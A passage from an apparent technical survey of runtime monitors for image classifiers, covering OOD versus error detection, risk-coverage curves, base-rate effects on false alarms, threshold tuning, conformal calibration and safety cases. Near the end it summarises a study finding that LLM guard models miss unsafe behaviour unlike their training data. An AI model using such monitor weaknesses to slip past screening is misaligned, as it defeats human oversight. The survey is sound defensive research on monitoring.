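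Any other input is out-of-model-scope (OMS). Two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes, while an input's OOD status depends only on the task and the training data.

Guérin and colleagues argue, in part, that nobody can say exactly where "out-of-distribution" begins. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test images by factors of 2, 3 and 4, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. None of these factors is an obvious boundary, but one can check whether the network labelled each image correctly. That check can also be ambiguous because it requires a correct label, and they ask whether a heavily brightened picture of a dog still shows a dog.

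They then used the known ID and OOD labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. The experiment covered 27 OOD datasets and two network designs. In most of the tests with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors, and the errors it missed were all on familiar images. It missed more under covariate shift and adversarial attack (deliberate alteration of inputs to cause errors), where it also rejected many correct predictions.

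The share of errors that a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector catches depends on the classifier's accuracy and the mix of images in the test. Suppose a classifier with 93% accuracy on familiar classes receives 10,000 images from those classes and 10,000 from new ones. It misclassifies 700 of the familiar images and all 10,000 of the new ones, so the detector catches 93% of all errors. If the classifier's accuracy is 73%, roughly that of the CIFAR-100 networks, the detector catches only 79%. The share falls much further when OOD inputs are rare.

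Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the monitors were judged on detecting OOD inputs or on catching the classifier's errors. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training embeddings and flags anything outside them, caught the most errors but had no such advantage in the OOD results. For monitors that needed a threshold, they used the one with the best F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are right, but an engineer couldn't choose that threshold in advance.

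Leaving out training images that the network misclassified improved the box monitor slightly, raising the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no change in the share of alarms that were right. Prototypes would probably benefit less. A single outlier can stretch a box, but prototypes are class averages, and one of the networks misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images, which would hardly move ten averages.

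SPROD builds extra prototypes from misclassified training images. This makes sense for OOD detection, because a waterbird pictured on land still belongs to a known class. But it also means SPROD will accept inputs that closely resemble images the original classifier got wrong, which is a problem if that classifier supplies the label.

### A distance score designed to catch errors

Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023), in *SENA*, built a distance-based monitor with errors as its target. It works separately for each class.

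1. Collect the embeddings of the class's training images, and separate the correctly classified ones from the misclassified ones.
2. Keep the correct embeddings that lie in the densest regions, equal in number to 10% of the training set.
3. Measure the distances among these representatives, and from them to the misclassified embeddings. Set the threshold from the range in which the two sets of distances overlap.
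4. Flag a new prediction if its average distance to the representatives of the predicted class exceeds the threshold.

Because of the fourth step, an image labelled "cat" can't pass by resembling dogs, as it can with the simplest prototype detector.

Ferreira and colleagues scored the monitors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection of errors and 0 for chance. Over 16 tests with new classes, SENA averaged 0.73 and the softmax score 0.44. Over 16 tests with altered images of known classes, SENA averaged 0.44 and the softmax score 0.31. SENA and Outside-the-Box raised many false alarms on the altered images, because a blurred or rotated picture can have an unusual embedding and still be classified correctly.

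The comparison probably puts the softmax score at a disadvantage, because Ferreira and colleagues chose its threshold using training images, on which the network makes few errors. Their rule against using any test data was realistic, though, and many papers in this field don't follow it.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Guérin and others have since included OOD detection alongside error detection. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which Guérin co-wrote, combines three monitors for a network that locates the runway in images taken during landing.

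- The first checks the operational design domain. It compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the range of approaches for which engineers designed the system.
- The second looks for OOD images. It measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and flags an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The third looks for errors. It compares the network's internal values with those it produced for correct detections in training.

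Under this scheme, a prototype detector belongs with the third monitor. Dario and colleagues reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input and its metadata. If a method uses the network's embedding, an alarm may mean that the input is unusual or that the network has misread an ordinary one, and nobody can tell from the score which it is. They therefore want researchers to test such methods, including Mahalanobis distance and k-NN, on how well they detect the network's errors, which most benchmark results for prototypes do not measure.

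The project also shows how easily a training set can include images outside the operational design domain. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the training images in the runway dataset fell within the domain they had defined, so they removed the rest before training.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a different definition of scope. An input is out of scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features its output normally relies on, and the system should then discard the prediction. This would catch a confident answer that rests on the wrong features, even if the answer is right. The definition doesn't cover errors the network makes when all the expected features are present.

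### Risk and coverage

A classifier that can decline to answer is called a selective classifier. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) describes it as a pair of functions: f gives the label, and g decides whether to accept it. Two quantities measure its performance:

coverage = accepted predictions / all inputs

selective risk = wrong accepted predictions / accepted predictions

A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every possible threshold. The ten inputs with invented scores from the first section serve as an example. Suppose the classifier labels the blurred cat "dog" and the other four ID animals correctly, so four of its ten labels are right. Lowering the threshold accepts the inputs in order of score, starting with the highest.

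| Inputs accepted | Coverage | Wrong labels accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat, cat | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| The same, and the airplane | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| The same, and the second dog | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| The same, and the fox, rabbit and blurred cat | 80% | 4 | 50% |
| All ten | 100% | 6 | 60% |

A perfect score would rank all four correct predictions first, so the risk would stay at zero up to a coverage of 40% and then climb to 60%. The ideal curve always starts to rise at a coverage equal to the classifier's accuracy, which is 84% for an ImageNet classifier in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection* (2023).

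The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) urges researchers who work on OOD detection, misclassification and uncertainty to adopt this measure, so that they can compare all their methods on the same task.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) objects that the curve also reflects the classifier's own accuracy. If an ensemble of networks makes fewer errors than a single network, the ensemble's curve will be lower even if its confidence score is no better at picking out errors. A hospital choosing between complete systems should count that advantage, since it cares how many errors remain. Researchers who want to compare only the confidence scores can remove much of the effect by subtracting the area under the ideal curve.

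Engineers often start from the error rate they can tolerate. *SIEVES* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, reports each method's coverage (the share of questions it answers) at error rates from 1% to 30%. Lowering the target error rate can greatly reduce coverage. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), a tenfold cut in the target reduced the best method's average coverage from 99.9% to 55.8%.

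The same benchmark measured how many OOD images selective classifiers accept. With the threshold set for 99% coverage of familiar images, the best ensemble accepted 46% of the OOD images on average. Lowering coverage to 70% reduced this to 15%, but it also meant rejecting 30% of the familiar images.

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, mixed equal numbers of familiar and OOD images and measured coverage, the share of images still accepted, at the threshold that restored the classifier's original accuracy. A perfect OOD detector would accept only the familiar images, giving 50% coverage. With a DenseNet and ODIN, the improved softmax detector, coverage was 43% when the OOD images were small ImageNet photographs and 52% when they were house numbers. Coverage can exceed 50% because the score also rejects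 some familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, so a few OOD images can be accepted without accuracy falling below its original level. With VGG16 and random noise as the OOD input, the plain softmax score kept only 9%, because the network tended to be more confident about noise than about photographs.

All these curves depend on the share of OOD inputs in the test. A curve measured on a test set that is half OOD doesn't apply to a system where one input in a hundred is OOD.

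### Alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD. The threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and 25% of OOD inputs. This FPR95 of 25% is better than most near-OOD results in the benchmarks.

- Of the 99,000 ID inputs, the detector flags 5%, or 4,950.
- Of the 1,000 OOD inputs, it flags 750 and accepts 250.

There are 5,700 alarms, and about 13% of them are right. In general, if π is the share of OOD inputs, t the share of them that the detector catches and a the false-alarm rate, then

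share of alarms that are right = πt / [πt + (1 − π)a]

The next table varies the share of OOD inputs and the false-alarm rate. Covariate shift could plausibly double the false-alarm rate, which nearly doubled in Balachandran's tests. For simplicity, the detector catches 75% of OOD inputs in every case.

| OOD inputs | False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Alarms that are right | OOD inputs accepted |
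|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 4,950 | 750 | 13% | 250 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 4,995 | 75 | 1.5% | 25 |
| 1% | 10% | 9,900 | 750 | 7.0% | 250 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9,990 | 75 | 0.7% | 25 |

The first two rows describe the same detector with the same AUROC and FPR95. A reviewer has to check about eight flagged inputs to find one that is OOD in the first row, and about 68 in the second. For half the alarms to be right when 1% of inputs are OOD, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%. A threshold that strict would also let more OOD inputs through.

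When wrong labels are counted, a prediction the detector accepts is only slightly more trustworthy than one made without the detector. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of ID inputs, and the detector is no better than chance at spotting ID errors, so it flags right and wrong ID predictions equally often. Without the detector, there are 4,950 errors on ID inputs and 1,000 on OOD inputs, an error rate of 5.95%. With it, about 4,700 ID errors and 250 OOD errors remain among the 94,300 accepted predictions, an error rate of 5.25%. Even a perfect OOD detector would catch only 1,000 of the 5,950 errors, or 17%, and leave an error rate of 5%.

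This count gives all errors equal weight, though some may be more serious than others. Mistaking a cat for a dog could be harmless in a system where mistaking a person for a shadow is fatal. A detector that removes three quarters of the worst errors can be worth having even if it barely changes the total. But it can't replace a check for errors on known classes. An engineer can add that check by flagging predictions with a low softmax score, which was among the best signals of such errors in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's comparison. Two checks raise more false alarms than one, so both thresholds need to be set to flag fewer predictions.

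### Choosing a threshold on known data

Engineers usually set the threshold to accept 95% of held-out familiar images. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how well thresholds work when engineers don't know what will go wrong. They used 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor, and nine threats: three sets of new classes, three kinds of covariate shift and three adversarial attacks. For each threat, they tuned the threshold on one of four sets of data:

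- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat itself
- familiar images and examples of the other eight threats
- all of these

Thresholds did best when the tuning data included the target threat and no others. This situation is unusual because, as Dang and colleagues point out, an engineer who had examples of the threat could usually train the classifier on them. Without such examples, tuning on familiar images alone worked better overall than adding the eight other threats. Adding them spread the scores of both right and wrong predictions so widely that the best threshold for the mixture did not suit any of the threats well.

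This result partly supports the third premise, since known data was the best available basis for a threshold, but it doesn't show that the resulting error rates are low enough. Dang and colleagues conclude that monitors perform worse against unknown threats than known ones, and that published results may therefore be too favourable.

The measure that an engineer optimises also matters. In 116 of 864 early experiments, tuning for the F1 score produced a threshold that rejected every input. Dang and colleagues then tried balancing the data, and also tried a different measure, the g-mean:

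g = √(share of errors caught × share of correct predictions accepted)

A monitor that rejects everything accepts no correct predictions, so its g-mean is zero. Thresholds tuned for the g-mean balanced missed errors and false alarms better than the usual rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions, which raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors.

However, the g-mean does not account for base rates. Suppose the same formula is applied to OOD inputs, and one threshold catches 75% of them and accepts 95% of ID inputs, while a lower-coverage threshold catches 90% and accepts 85%. The second has the higher g-mean, 0.87 compared with 0.84. If 1,000 of 100,000 inputs are OOD, it catches 150 more of them but raises 9,900 more false alarms, or 66 for each extra catch. It is better only if missing an OOD input is more than 66 times as harmful as a false alarm. For an engineer who can estimate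 these harms, the estimates are a better basis for choosing a threshold than the g-mean.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns held-out familiar images into a guarantee about false alarms. If there are n held-out images, a new input x gets the value

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores at or below S(x)) / (n + 1)

and the detector flags it if p(x) ≤ α, where α is the false-alarm rate the engineer will tolerate. With 99 held-out images and an α of 5%, the detector flags an input if no more than four of them have scores as low as its own. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the held-out images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore lands among the lowest five with a probability of 5%.

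This reasoning doesn't depend on the shape of the classes, so it holds even when the Gaussian model is wrong. It holds for badly placed prototypes too, because the guarantee covers only false alarms, not misses. A detector that assigned random scores would also have a 5% false-alarm rate, but it would miss 95% of OOD inputs.

The 5% is also an average over many possible sets of held-out images. With 99 images, the actual rate for a particular threshold can easily be from 2% to 10%. With 1,000 images, it is usually between about 3.7% and 6.4%. The average doesn't apply to each class separately unless the engineer calibrates each class on its own images.

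The guarantee no longer holds when new familiar inputs come from a different distribution than the held-out ones. A new camera can cause this, and so can a change in how common the classes are, even if every image looks the same as before. In the earlier example of a compact and a varied class, the overall false-alarm rate was 5% because the classes were equally common. If the varied class, with its rate of 10%, grows to 90% of the inputs, the overall rate rises to about 9%. Calibrating on the network's training images invalidates the guarantee from the start, and updating the prototypes during use can invalidate it later.

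Another kind of guarantee limits how often accepted predictions are wrong. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how to use a labelled sample to choose an acceptance rule that keeps this error rate, called the selective risk, below a target with high probability. In the simpler case where the rule is fixed in advance, if 299 accepted predictions are all correct, the engineer can be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, because a rule with a 1% risk would produce 299 correct predictions only 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹).

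If the engineer draws this sample from the inputs the system receives in use, the sample includes OOD inputs in their natural proportion, and the guarantee covers them too. The guarantee therefore addresses whether to trust a prediction more directly than a false-alarm rate does. But it requires labeled deployment data, and it no longer applies when the mix of inputs changes.

### What to do after an alarm

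The simplest response is to give no answer, which works when a missing answer does no harm. A program that sorts holiday photographs can leave an odd picture unsorted. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, the patient loses only a second opinion when the software gives no result.

Human review suits decisions that can wait, if the reviewers can recognise what the classifier could not. The time it takes depends on the base rate. At one minute each, the 5,700 alarms in the example take 95 hours to review. Because 87% of them concern ordinary inputs, reviewers may well get used to dismissing alarms and dismiss real ones too. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it.

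A machine that is already moving needs a fallback, such as a slower speed or a simpler controller that doesn't depend on the classifier. Waiting for a person may take too long. In the Tempe crash, the software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A fallback can also cause a collision, for example if a car brakes hard for no reason.

False alarms also add up quickly in a video stream. A detector that checks ten frames a second with a 5% false-alarm rate flags one ordinary frame every two seconds on average. An engineer can require several flagged frames in a row before the system reacts. This delays the reaction, and it removes fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent from frame to frame, because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to trigger the same mistakes.

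Different causes call for different responses. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car that may need to handle a blurred road sign differently from a kind of sign it has never seen. A second look from closer up might be enough for the blurred sign, but it won't make the new kind of sign familiar. A single distance score can't separate the two cases, which is a practical reason to check image quality separately, as Dario and colleagues do.

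A steady rise in alarms may mean the environment has changed. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring over several time scales to catch both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse, and slow ones, such as plants growing around a farm robot. If the change is lasting, engineers may have to retrain both the classifier and the detector.

### Requirements for safety assurance

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by documents, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues' 2025 review describes what OOD detection should contribute to a safety case. They ask engineers to set measurable requirements before development begins, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, because a developer can't act on a request for "a robust OOD detector". The base-rate example suggests also stating the expected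 share of OOD inputs, since depending on that share, the same two rates can mean that one alarm in eight is useful or only one in 68.

Testing should be independent. In the process the review describes, people outside the development team verify the model before deployment, using data the developers did not train it on. The evidence must then link the detector's mistakes to hazards in the whole system. Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that equate "in-distribution" with "safe" and "out-of-distribution" with "unsafe". A detector that is right 99% of the time can still allow serious accidents in the remaining 1%, so they recommend redundant checks.

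They also point out that an unfamiliar input may be harmless. In one of their examples, a robot trained to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should work equally well under black ceilings, but a general OOD detector may raise an alarm because it has no information about which features matter for the task. Prototype-based detectors share this weakness to the extent that the embedding includes irrelevant features such as ceiling color.

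A detector in a fast-moving machine must also finish within a guaranteed time, but the review found that few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case. The safety case has to remain valid after deployment, so when the environment or the detector changes, engineers need to revise the evidence along with the software.

### Evidence from benchmarks and from use

Hodge and colleagues report that only limited work has verified OOD detection in safety-critical domains. Several studies address such domains, but with benchmark data:

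| Domain | Study | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Henriksson and colleagues | CIFAR-10, with small photographs, house numbers and noise as OOD images |
| Aviation | Dario and colleagues | Synthetic runway images from Google Earth Studio, some with added blur, fog or noise |
| Medicine | *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* | Medical image datasets |
| Text screening | *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* | Collected examples of seven kinds of unsafe behaviour |

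The text-screening study, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), is the closest to a current use. Companies often deploy a language model with a guard model, which screens prompts and responses for safety problems. The study found that guard models often fail on kinds of problems absent from their training data, and that adding an OOD detector can improve detection. If the detector flags a text as unfamiliar, that is a reason to doubt the guard model's "safe" verdict. However, the result depends on the test examples, and a benchmark can't show how many harmless but unusual messages the detector would flag in real traffic.

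These four studies show what a detector can distinguish under conditions the researchers chose. None follows a detector through daily use, so they can't establish how often unfamiliar inputs arrive in a hospital, whether the false-alarm rate stays where engineers set it, or what staff do when the alarm goes off.

A field study could measure false alarms fairly easily, but misses are much harder to count. In the base-rate example, 250 OOD inputs are among 94,300 accepted ones. A random sample of 1,000 would contain two or three of them, and finding 100 would require labeling nearly 38,000 inputs.
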